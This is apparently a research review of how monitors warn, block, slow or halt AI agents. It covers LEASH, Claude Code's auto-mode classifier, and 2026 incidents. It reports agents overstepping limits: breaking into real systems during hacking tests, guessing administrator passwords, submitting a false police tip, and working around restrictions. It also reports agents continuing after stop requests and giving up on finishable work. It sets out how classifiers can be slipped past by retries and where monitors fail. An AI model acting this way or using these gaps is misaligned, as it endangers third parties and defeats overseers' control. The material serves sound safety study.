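No rule in the main experiments used the hard stop, so the only evidence about halting comes from soft blocks that escalated. Elkoussy and Perez warn that ending a run partway through a transaction could leave a real system in an inconsistent state. Their arithmetic tools had no lasting effects, so the benchmark could not measure that harm.

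### LEASH: handing the task to a stronger agent

A monitor can also respond by replacing the agent. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gives computer tasks to a small, cheap agent and hands them to a stronger one when the small agent seems likely to fail. This is mainly meant to save money, but a safety monitor must similarly decide when to call on an expensive reviewer.

The trigger is a statistical score based on the small model's hidden states. LEASH stores hidden states from 99 earlier tasks, with a record of whether each attempt succeeded, and compares new ones with them:

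> score = (distance to past successes)² − (distance to past failures)²

The distance is a Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the numbers in a hidden state normally vary, both separately and together. If the squared distances are 9 to the successes and 5 to the failures, the score is 4. A higher score means the state looks more like past failures.

LEASH calculates a score when the agent receives the task and another after each action. Wang, Oh and colleagues set the thresholds according to how many tasks they were prepared to hand over. They aimed for 25% at the start and 50% overall, so the later check had to select a third of the tasks that remained:

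> (0.50 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 1/3

LEASH based the later threshold on the highest score in each earlier task, because a single high score triggers a handover. If only 1% of steps exceed a threshold and steps are independent, a 50-step task has about a 40% chance of crossing it at least once. In the tests, LEASH handed over between 43% and 64% of tasks, so even this method only roughly met its target.

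Once the stronger agent has taken over, it keeps the task to the end, and the small model is used only for monitoring. Every three steps, LEASH gives the small model the current screen and the history, and scores its hidden state as it proposes an action, which is never carried out. If the score is high enough, LEASH discards the stronger agent's pending action and asks that agent to reassess its progress and choose again with more reasoning. The stronger agent doesn't see the small model's proposal and may choose its original action again. LEASH can intervene up to six times per task, but it stops once two interventions have changed the action.

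The tests used 262 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. The stronger agent was Claude Opus 5, which completed 72.9% of the tasks alone at $0.51 each. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the result of handing over almost the same share of tasks at random:

| Small agent | Success alone | Success with random handover | Success with LEASH | Tasks LEASH handed over | LEASH cost per task |
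|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 42.4% | 60.0% | 67.2% | 45.4% | $0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 37.4% | 61.7% | 73.7% | 64.1% | $0.41 |
| Nemotron-3 | 45.0% | 55.4% | 66.0% | 43.1% | $0.35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.9% | 63.3% | 69.9% | 51.1% | $0.36 |

LEASH did better than random handover with every small agent. With Qwen3.5-35B, it roughly matched Opus working alone, completing 193 tasks to Opus's 191, and cost 19% less. The comparison slightly favours LEASH, because it also used Opus as a manager to divide each task into steps and check progress, which Opus did not have when working alone.

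The timing of the handover mattered too. On the tasks that LEASH handed over most often, it succeeded 64.6% of the time at $0.67 per task. When the researchers shuffled the handover times, success fell to 60.4% and the cost rose to $0.79.

Even so, the score for individual steps is a weak signal. For the two small agents the researchers reported, a step from a failed part of a task scored higher than a step from a successful part 61% and 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is acceptable in LEASH because a false alarm costs some extra money and the stronger agent still does the work. If the same score triggered a halt, false alarms would leave many good tasks unfinished.

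Much of the improvement measured with the observer may be chance variation between runs. Adding the observer to the Qwen3.5-35B system raised success from 67.9% to 73.7%, or 15 more tasks. But the observer intervened in only 31 tasks, where successes rose from 15 to 20. The other ten extra successes came from tasks in which it never intervened. Wang, Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they have not isolated the effect of the interventions.

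### Claude Code: from permission requests to auto mode

In manual mode, Claude Code asks permission before it edits files or runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Users seem to look harder at larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

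An experiment gives more direct evidence of inattention. Through a research company, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among testers who had seen at least 50 requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. Still, the gap between the testers and auto mode is large, and the decline over a session fits the idea that people stop reading repetitive requests.

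Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission requests with a classifier, a second model that reviews actions before they run. Anthropic launched it as a preview on 24 March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default on several plans in August. Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, lists it as the usual starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

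Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set for particular commands. Most file reading, and most editing inside the project folder, then goes ahead without review. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests. By default it blocks actions such as these:

- destroying data or sending it outside, for example by deleting files that existed before the session or publishing private code
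- weakening security, for example by switching off logs or changing the agent's own permissions
- trusting unknown sources, for example by downloading a program and running it immediately
- bypassing review, for example by releasing software to customers without the usual checks

The classifier also has to judge whether the user authorised the action. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name. Auto mode would block that, since the job might belong to someone else.

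The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. The agent therefore can't argue its way past the classifier, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. However, the classifier may be unable to distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented.

Review has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the case before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on 10,000 tool calls by its own staff, 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

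| | Harmless calls blocked | Real oversteps missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through more than twice as many oversteps. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

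Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks before and after the changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. None of the attacks succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average against recent Claude models with permission checks switched off, so auto mode had little room to improve the result.

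Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users may choose different modes for different kinds of work, so the difference may not be due to the classifier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

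Auto mode can also warn Claude. A separate program scans the results of tool calls and, if one looks like an attempted injection, adds a warning that Claude should treat the content with suspicion. If Claude delegates work to another agent and the classifier flags what it did, Claude still receives that agent's report, with a warning at the top.

### When repeated blocks bring in a person

When auto mode blocks an action, it returns a reason, and Claude can look for a safer way to continue. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one more attempt instead of ending the session. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and asks the user to approve the next step. Approving it restarts auto mode.

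An honest agent should rarely reach the limit of 20. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, reaching it would take 5,000 calls on average, though false alarms may cluster when an agent retries similar commands.

The limit of three is less reassuring for dangerous actions. If each attempt had a 17% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one of three would succeed is:

> 1 − 0.83³ = 43%

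The 43% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. A classifier that has blocked one command will probably block a close variation too, so the real figure may be well below that. But an agent that can try again still gets more chances to find something the classifier misses.

The limits work differently when an agent runs unattended. Anthropic originally said that Claude Code ended such a run when it reached a limit, because there was nobody to ask. Anthropic's current documentation says the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working. It explains that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, in which case ending the run would waste good work. The change also removes an automatic halt from the sessions people are least likely to be watching.

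To lift a single block, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough to let Claude overwrite a project's shared history, because the user must also say which branch. Permission normally covers one action, so the classifier will block the next one unless the user has given standing approval. For a few categories, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, no approval works within auto mode, and the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

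### Which levels are well developed

It would be fair to suggest that most agent monitors block single actions and few slow an agent down. Four systems are too few to establish what most monitors do, but these four largely fit the pattern:

| | MI9 | AgentLTL | LEASH | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning without a block | None to the agent | Log entry only | None | Suspicious content or reports |
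| Block on one call | Yes | Yes | Discards some pending actions | Yes |
| Lasting limit on the agent | Planning, tools or isolation | None | Replaces the agent | None, apart from pauses for approval |
| Halt | Last resort, not tested separately | Tested only after repeated soft blocks | None | No longer automatic in unattended runs |
| Release | Manual review, for planning only | Next acceptable call | None after handover | User approval, with exceptions |

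Blocking is the best-developed response. AgentLTL and auto mode both have detailed rules for it, and their developers have measured some of its drawbacks as well as its benefits. It is also the easiest level to design, because a block ends with the call it stops, while a slowdown has to last for many calls and designers must decide when to lift it.

None of the four systems makes an agent act less often as a graded response to danger. Wang, Singhal and colleagues mention limits on the rate of tool calls as one kind of rule MI9 could enforce, but they did not test them separately. If limits on what an agent may do also count as a slowdown, MI9 has two such levels, planning intervention and tool restriction, though nobody has shown that they reduce harm in real use. Auto mode's pause also slows an agent, but only until the user approves an action.

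Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that existing policy software is too limited because it can only allow or deny a request. Tallam proposes six more responses: pause the agent, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the call, defer it until a condition is met, or roll back its effects. Narrowing permissions is the closest of these to a slowdown. Tallam has built and tested the software that makes the decisions, but has not tried the full design on live agents.

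Rollback is more developed. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system for coding agents. When the approver blocks a command, the system undoes it and tells the agent why. This lets a monitor judge a command by its consequences, at least where the system can reverse them.

Halts have been tested much less than blocks. In the AgentLTL results, every model lost some correct answers when runs were ended early, which suggests one reason to use halts sparingly. Release has received even less attention. Of the four systems, only auto mode specifies in any detail who may lift a restriction and how much the permission covers.

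## Whether agents heed warnings and stop when they should

A warning prevents harm only if its recipient acts on it. Jules Bianchi did not slow enough under double yellow flags at Suzuka, and agents also continue after signs that they should stop. The sign is sometimes a message from a monitor, but more often it is an ordinary error message from the system the agent is working on.

### Carrying on at a dead end

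In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects and introduced twelve kinds of fault into the agents' working environment, one at a time. Eight models attempted the tasks in 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each.

Six of the faults were persistent barriers, such as a read-only folder, that only someone with more access could remove. Three prevented testing but let the agent edit the code. Two cleared after one or two failed calls, and in the last case the bug was already gone. An agent would therefore do badly if it always asked for help or never did.

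For each persistent barrier, the researchers set out what an agent had to see before it could reasonably conclude it was stuck. If the administrator account owned the project folder, the agent had to have an edit refused and then either see who owned the folder or try to change its permissions and fail. If the connection to the environment broke, the agent needed three failures in a row, because the temporary version of that fault cleared after two.

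Agents facing a persistent barrier saw enough evidence of it in 98.6% of runs, after an average of about 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34.0% of runs continued to the 80-step limit. The standard tools let agents stop honestly by ending the run and marking the work as unverified.

In 3.9% of runs, an agent made an unsafe request after it already had enough evidence, usually by guessing administrator passwords or trying to read protected credentials. The count includes requests that the system refused. Chen and colleagues detected no unsafe requests before that point, but the evidence was complete so early that most of each run came after it.

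### The option of calling a person

The researchers repeated the runs after giving agents a tool that ended the run and sent a person a report on the problem, with instructions on when to use it. Agents still took about 7.5 steps to see enough evidence, but they then made an average of 17.5 calls, down from 38.9. The share of runs reaching the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with an unsafe request after the evidence fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Shorter runs leave less time for unsafe requests, so the tool may not have changed what agents tried at any given stage.

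The effect varied greatly between models:

| Model | Calls after enough evidence, without the tool | Fewer calls with the tool | Runs reaching the limit, without the tool | Runs reaching the limit, with the tool | Runs in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.5 | 8.9 | 0% | 0% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.1 | 6.8 | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2 | 42.4 | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% |
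| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.5 | 30.4 | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.9 | 45.0 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 30.4 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 21.9 | 4.2 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 14.6 | 0.9 | 0.6% | 0% | 19.7% |

The tool made the most difference to models that had persisted longest. The two Qwen models used the tool least, and even without it they seldom reached the limit because they usually submitted their work as unverified. Skill at repairs poorly predicts when a model will stop. When there was no fault, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol (67.6% against 71.6%), but at a dead end it made five times as many further calls.

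The type of fault mattered too. When a software package the project needed was missing, agents asked for help in only 2 of 264 runs. Some tried to write a substitute, which can be a sensible response or another way of refusing to stop.

A report also has to contain enough information for someone to take over. GPT-5.6 Terra, acting as judge, rated 74.1% of the reports sufficient. Nearly all named the obstacle and the help required, but 35.7% did not fully describe what the agent had already done or tested. Terra rated its own reports highest. It was not told which model had written each report, but it may still favor its own style, and the researchers did not check its ratings against human ratings.

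Agents are much worse at asking for help when no error message points to the problem. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) leaves necessary information out of a task and gives the agent a tool for asking a person. Models solved 75–89% of tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to judge when to ask. One 32-billion-parameter model improved after training that rewarded it for asking the necessary questions without asking too many.

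### Giving up too soon

Being able to call a person also led a few agents to abandon work they could have finished. In one of the temporary faults, the environment refused two calls and then recovered. Agents handed over to a person in 10 of the 816 runs with this fault. Nine of those runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra and one was by Kimi K2.5, and none of the ten produced a submitted repair.

All ten agents had first encountered the fault while using the file editor. In another 14 runs, the same two models encountered it in the same way but kept working. All 14 runs produced a repair, and eight of the repairs passed the tests. The ten agents could therefore probably have completed some of the tasks they abandoned.

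Terra's success rate across the two temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7% when it had the option of calling a person, a loss of 13 repairs in 204 runs. Five of the 13 were lost under the other temporary fault, where no agent handed over to a person, so early handovers explain only part of the drop. The drop was also small enough to be due to chance.

The large fall in wasted calls outweighs the ten early handovers, at least in this mix of faults. A company whose systems often fail for a few seconds and then recover would see more early handovers. It could have its monitor retry harmless calls automatically before accepting a handover. Chen and colleagues tried automatic retries with Qwen3-Coder 30B, and the temporary fault cleared in all 102 runs. However, that model had also recovered every time without them, so the test could not show a benefit. Terra is the obvious model to test next.

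### Reminders during a run

Qwen3-Coder 30B seldom asked for help, so the researchers gave it a monitor that looked for the same kind of evidence in the agent's tool results. When the agent could not edit a file that belonged to the administrator and also failed to change the file's permissions, the monitor sent a reminder that listed these facts. The reminder also prompted the agent to consider what it could still do and included a partly completed report in case it chose to hand over. The agent could ignore the reminder.

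The test used 102 new tasks and five persistent barriers. With the monitor, requests for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of runs. The monitor could issue reminders for only four of the barriers, and requests on those four rose from 21 to 158 in 408 runs. It issued none for the fifth, a lost connection, and requests there hardly changed (62 without the monitor and 59 with it). This contrast is good evidence that the reminders caused the increase, though the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the partly completed report.

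After each request, a script removed the barrier and let the agent continue. The share of runs that ended in a successful repair rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. A person would take longer than a script to fix the problem, so the benefit in practice would depend on how quickly help arrives. The monitor raised no false alarms in 149 tasks without a fault.

*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) compared four kinds of assistance with none, using three models and 90 programming tasks, for 1,350 runs. A monitor looked for agents that were repeating calls or persisting with an approach that wasn't working. After a justified intervention against a long detour, agents made a real change of approach between 61.6% and 90.9% of the time, depending on the setting. Brief reminders had the highest overall response rate, so a longer warning is not necessarily better. Even so, agents fixed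 about as many bugs as they did without assistance, so abandoning a bad approach did not necessarily lead them to a good one.

### A rule against long runs

Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, tested warnings on an agent system in everyday use. Deng labelled each step as exploring, executing, planning or verifying, and looked for sequences associated with failure. The resulting monitor, Governor, has seven rules. When one applies, Governor adds a warning to the agent's next prompt, and the agent may follow or ignore the warning. For example, after 12 exploratory steps in a row, Governor warns the agent to stop and try a different approach.

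Deng introduced Governor partway through eight days of data collection:

| | Before Governor | After Governor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 101 | 246 |
| Successful runs | 88.1% | 94.3% |
| Average tokens per run (units of text processed) | 275,000 | 154,000 |

Deng did not assign runs at random, so the later tasks may have been easier. The rise in success falls just short of statistical significance on the test Governor uses to adjust its own rules (3.1, against a threshold of 3.84). Deng also did not measure how often agents followed the warnings, so the lower token use could have other causes.

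Runs that received a warning succeeded 96.4% of the time, compared with 86.8% for later runs that did not. This difference is weak evidence about the warnings' effect, because a run that fails in its first few steps ends before most of the rules can apply.

One rule was meant to end any run that reached 12 steps, treating its length as a sign of trouble. Deng switched the rule off after finding that runs longer than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time. Ending those runs would have stopped about 37 successful ones for every failing one. Failed runs in this system tended to be short, so the rule would mostly have stopped agents working steadily through a long task.

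Deng also analysed 2,000 runs by a different agent, SWE-agent, and found the opposite pattern, with failed runs averaging 30.1 steps and successful ones 16.0. A limit on length could therefore save effort with SWE-agent but cut off runs by the first system that would have succeeded. The exact figures for the first system need some caution, because Deng gives an average of 8.7 steps for all 347 runs but 22.2 and 14.0 for the two groups that make them up.

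### Corrections attached to tool results

Agents may stop following advice given at the start of a long task. *AgentTether* measured this in 173 reruns of failed customer-service tasks, in which the agent began with a diagnosis of its earlier mistake and instructions for avoiding it. After one step, 99% of the agents were still following the instructions, but the share fell to 71% by step 5 and to below half by step 13.

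The paper attributes the decline to agents returning to old habits as the advice gets older. The data don't establish that, because an agent that broke one instruction counted as non-compliant for the rest of the run. If agents had a constant 5% chance of breaking an instruction at each step, with no forgetting, about half would have broken one by step 13 (0.95¹³ ≈ 51% still compliant). Either way, one early warning is not enough for a long run.

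*AgentTether* therefore checks the agent throughout the rerun. One check scores how far each action departs from the task and the advice, and compares the score with a threshold that depends on the type of action:

- 0.35 for destructive actions
- 0.50 for most others
- 0.55 for gathering information

A lower threshold makes the monitor quicker to intervene. A second model also has to confirm high-risk cases before the monitor acts on them.

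To avoid reacting to a single odd step, the monitor uses a moving average:

> new average = 0.3 × latest score + 0.7 × previous average

Suppose the average is 0.20 and the agent starts taking actions that score 0.75. The average rises to 0.37, then 0.48, then 0.56. The monitor would intervene on the third step for ordinary actions, but on the first for a destructive one.

That intervention could still come too late, because the agent receives the correction only with the tool's result. If the call has already deleted a customer's account, the correction can only influence what the agent does next.

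In the main tests, an agent based on Qwen3.7-max failed 123 of 261 tasks at its first attempt and then had up to three more:

| Help given on the later attempts | Tasks repaired, out of 123 |
|---|---|
| None | 53 |
| Diagnosis and advice at the start | 74 |
| Diagnosis, advice and corrections during the run | 85 |

The diagnosis accounts for more of the improvement than the corrections do. The corrections helped mainly in banking, which had the longest tasks. The agent completed 13 banking tasks only with the corrections and 3 only without them. In the airline tasks, the corrections helped in two cases and hurt in two.

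The three banking tasks that went wrong received an average of 29.3 interventions each, compared with 11.3 for the 13 that benefited. Repeated warnings around a necessary action seem to have made the agent keep revising its plan instead of carrying it out. With only three cases, it is also possible that the agent received more warnings because it was already struggling.

### Deciding when to hand over a decision

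Agents also differ in how sure they have to be before they act alone. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight models to make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the decision to a person. The main tests used four sets of real human decisions, usually with 250 cases per condition.

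The right choice depends on the cost of a mistake. If p is the chance that the prediction is correct, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of an error. Handing over costs the person's time. The model should therefore hand over when:

> p < 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error)

The threshold is 75% if an error costs four times as much as a review, and 98% if it costs 50 times as much.

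To find each model's own threshold, the researchers told it how accurate a simple statistical rule had been in similar cases. They then estimated the accuracy at which the model would hand over half the time. A higher threshold means that it hands over more often:

| Family | Models and thresholds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | mini 53%, nano 91% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B 56%, 397B 81% |
| Mistral | Small 24B 85%, Mixtral 8x7B over 100% |
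| Llama | 4 Maverick 92%, 3.3 70B over 100% |

The thresholds over 100% come from extending a straight line through the results. They suggest that the model would hand over more than half its decisions even if told that the rule was always right. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, since the prompts did not mention costs. But if a company replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano, a model from the same family, its staff could suddenly have many more decisions to review.

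Without the figure from the statistical rule, models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct two of the models, using a case in which an error cost four times as much as a review. The table gives the share of correct choices between acting and handing over:

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
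| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| State the relative costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Allow more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Do both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen improved substantially only with both changes. It apparently needed the costs to reason about and the time to reason about them.

Further training worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen on worked examples that used the stated accuracy to calculate the expected cost of an error, then compared that with the cost of a review. Qwen then made the right choice almost every time, including on film recommendations, which were not in its training data.

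The trained model still needed to be told the accuracy. Without that figure, it made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and correct choices fell to about 84%. They fell to between 48% and 68% when an error was treated as four times as bad as a review. The training had taught the model to do the calculation but not to judge how likely it was to be right. An agent deciding whether to delete a file rarely has a reliable figure for that likelihood.

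### Asking an agent to stop

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested direct instructions to agents, including equivalents of a warning, a slowdown and a halt. The agents connected to a server that sent them requests to stay out, limit their activity, note a warning or stop work already under way.

Requests to stay out worked fairly well. Between 55% and 100% of agents withdrew when asked, depending on the model, except for an open-weight Llama model that mostly failed to respond. Milder signals had little effect. A request to slow down had no measurable effect, and in 100 trials no agent passed a warning on to the person it was working for.

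GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini kept working after all 40 requests to stop partway through a task, running another 2.5 commands on average, roughly the rest of the task. When the request appeared in a tool's output, neither model mentioned it. When it came as a message in the conversation, both acknowledged it every time but continued anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of trials on the same task.

These are old models and small samples, so current agents may comply more often. Developers also have good reason to make agents distrust instructions in tool output, because attackers can hide instructions there. If a monitor sends its warnings through tool output, better defences against attackers may make agents less likely to heed them. The monitor needs a channel that the agent can recognise as genuine and that outsiders cannot write to.

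Munirathinam also tested software around the agent that ended the run when it detected the stop signal. The software stopped the agent in all 120 trials, across six models. When stopping depended on the agents' cooperation, they stopped 23% of the time on the same task.

### When a warning is enough

The choice between a warning and an enforced block depends on how often the agent complies and how much harm it can do if it does not. Suppose that p is now the chance that an action is harmful, c is the chance that the agent heeds a warning, H is the cost of the harm and B is the cost of blocking a harmless action. If a false warning costs nothing and a block always works, blocking is better when:

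> p × (1 − c) × H > (1 − p) × B

If an action has a 10% chance of being harmful and the agent heeds 80% of warnings, blocking the action is worthwhile when the harm would be more than 45 times as bad as a mistaken block. If the agent heeds only 23% of warnings, the threshold drops to about 12 times.

A warning is therefore usually enough for an agent that is repeating a search or wasting calls on a locked folder. If the agent ignores one warning, little damage is done, and the monitor can send another. A block might stop useful work, as Elkoussy and Perez found when AgentLTL's blocks ended runs early.

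Deleting a live database or sending private data to a stranger needs an enforced limit, because one ignored warning could cause the harm. The monitor can still explain why it blocked the call. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that blocks calls if they break formally checked rules, and reports that explanations cut blocked calls from 983 to 719. With explanations, agents also went on to complete 9.1% of denied actions after meeting the missing requirement, such as getting a user's confirmation, compared with 5.5% without them. Many of the other denied actions may have been ones that should never have gone ahead.

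A monitor could first send a stuck agent a reminder, then pause the run if the agent continues for another ten steps without new evidence. Even when agents could call a person, more than half of the runs that Chen and colleagues studied continued for more than ten steps after the evidence was complete. The pause would depend on what the agent had seen, so it would not penalise a long run that was still making progress. But it would come too late for an agent that started guessing passwords on the second step, so access to credentials would need its own limit from the start.

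## Anthropic's 2026 incidents: agents that were noticed late

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed a series of cases in which its Claude models, working as agents, acted on real websites and computer systems in ways the company had not intended. Anthropic took more than two months to notice one of these cases and about seven months to notice another.

### Four kinds of unintended action

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour:

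- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a payment or an access token
- getting around limits in the tool Claude used to fetch web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in one case Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them.

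Anthropic classed most of the cases as "persistence". According to its definition, quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), this means that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. The programming agents that Chen and colleagues tested at dead ends tended to behave similarly.

Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had reported in July and September.

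### The tip to the Philadelphia police

In July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and included a form for sending tips to the police. Claude filled in the form, writing, "I may have information regarding this case." It added that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the website gave no description of the killer.

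Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude was instructed never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting a form.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| After 18 September | Anthropic discovers it | More than 62 |
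| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police, who find the tip in their records, marked as spam | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The discovery date is the least certain. It comes from a TechCrunch report, relayed in Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), that Anthropic found the tip more than two months after Claude sent it. If the report is right, detection took at least three-quarters of the 81 days, and Anthropic told the police within 19 days of finding the tip.

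The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They also said that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement, so faster detection and reporting alone would not have satisfied them.

### Which stage failed

In Philadelphia, detection alone used up far more time than the timing condition allowed.

How much time Anthropic had depends on what counts as the harm. If the harm was giving the police a false statement, it happened the moment Claude sent the form, and only a monitor that held the call could have prevented it. If the harm would have been a detective following a false lead, Anthropic probably had hours or days, and an alert that evening and a phone call the next morning might have been enough. The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator, so a filter that Anthropic did not control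 limited the damage.

Detection was slow because Anthropic did not monitor most of its tests live. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledged that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Sampling can show how common a behaviour is but is a poor way to find a single bad run. If a monitor reads a random 5% of transcripts (an invented figure), it has a 95% chance of missing any particular one. The same behaviour would have to occur in 45 runs for the monitor to have a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

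Faster monitoring might still have missed the tip. A monitor that checked Claude's actions against its instructions would have found no rule against submitting forms. The classifier Anthropic built in August looks for models that aggressively probe or escape their test environment, or unexpectedly gain internet access. Haiku was supposed to be online, so its tip might not have triggered an alert. Someone first had to decide that a test agent should not message strangers, and then give the monitor that rule.

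### Break-ins that lasted for hours

The timing was more favourable in four earlier incidents, which Anthropic analysed on 9 September. All four happened in tests of hacking ability built by the same outside partner. Claude had to retrieve a piece of secret data from a fictional target. The prompts said it had no internet access, but an error in the test environment had left the connection open. Claude then broke into real systems:

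- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, downloading user data and deleting records.
- An unreleased research model broke into several outside accounts, but stopped when it realised they were real.
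- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

The incidents comprised seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours. If the first suspicious action had come one hour into a 10-hour run, and staff had then taken about 2 hours 48 minutes to stop the agent, as OpenAI did in its September incident, more than six hours of the run would have remained. If anyone had been watching, even a response that slow could have prevented some of the damage.

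Instead, Anthropic found the incidents by searching old records. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That scan missed a group of transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, when staff were assembling files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. By then the Philadelphia tip was more than seven weeks old. The search may not have included that run, or it may have found the tip and ranked it as less serious.

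The break-ins also show that a statement in a prompt does little when nothing enforces it. Claude was told that it had no internet access when it did, which gave it a reason to treat the real systems it found as part of the simulation. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and to verify before each evaluation that the environment is isolated.

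An instruction would probably have helped more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5, which might not have stopped. When researchers reran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcripts with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. When they made Mythos 5's surroundings look more real, it acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

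The Opus 4.6 case is different because the model tried to stop and couldn't. A working way to end the task might have prevented the break-in, even without a monitor.

Sealing the test environment would have prevented all four incidents, but some tests need the internet. When the UK AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests, it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

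Anthropic also changed its mind about how serious the cases were. In July it described the first three as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned with bias and acted recklessly, and that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. The mild assessment of the October cases may hold, since they did little known damage, but it is a first assessment and could also change.

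### Pausing tests, then cutting off the internet

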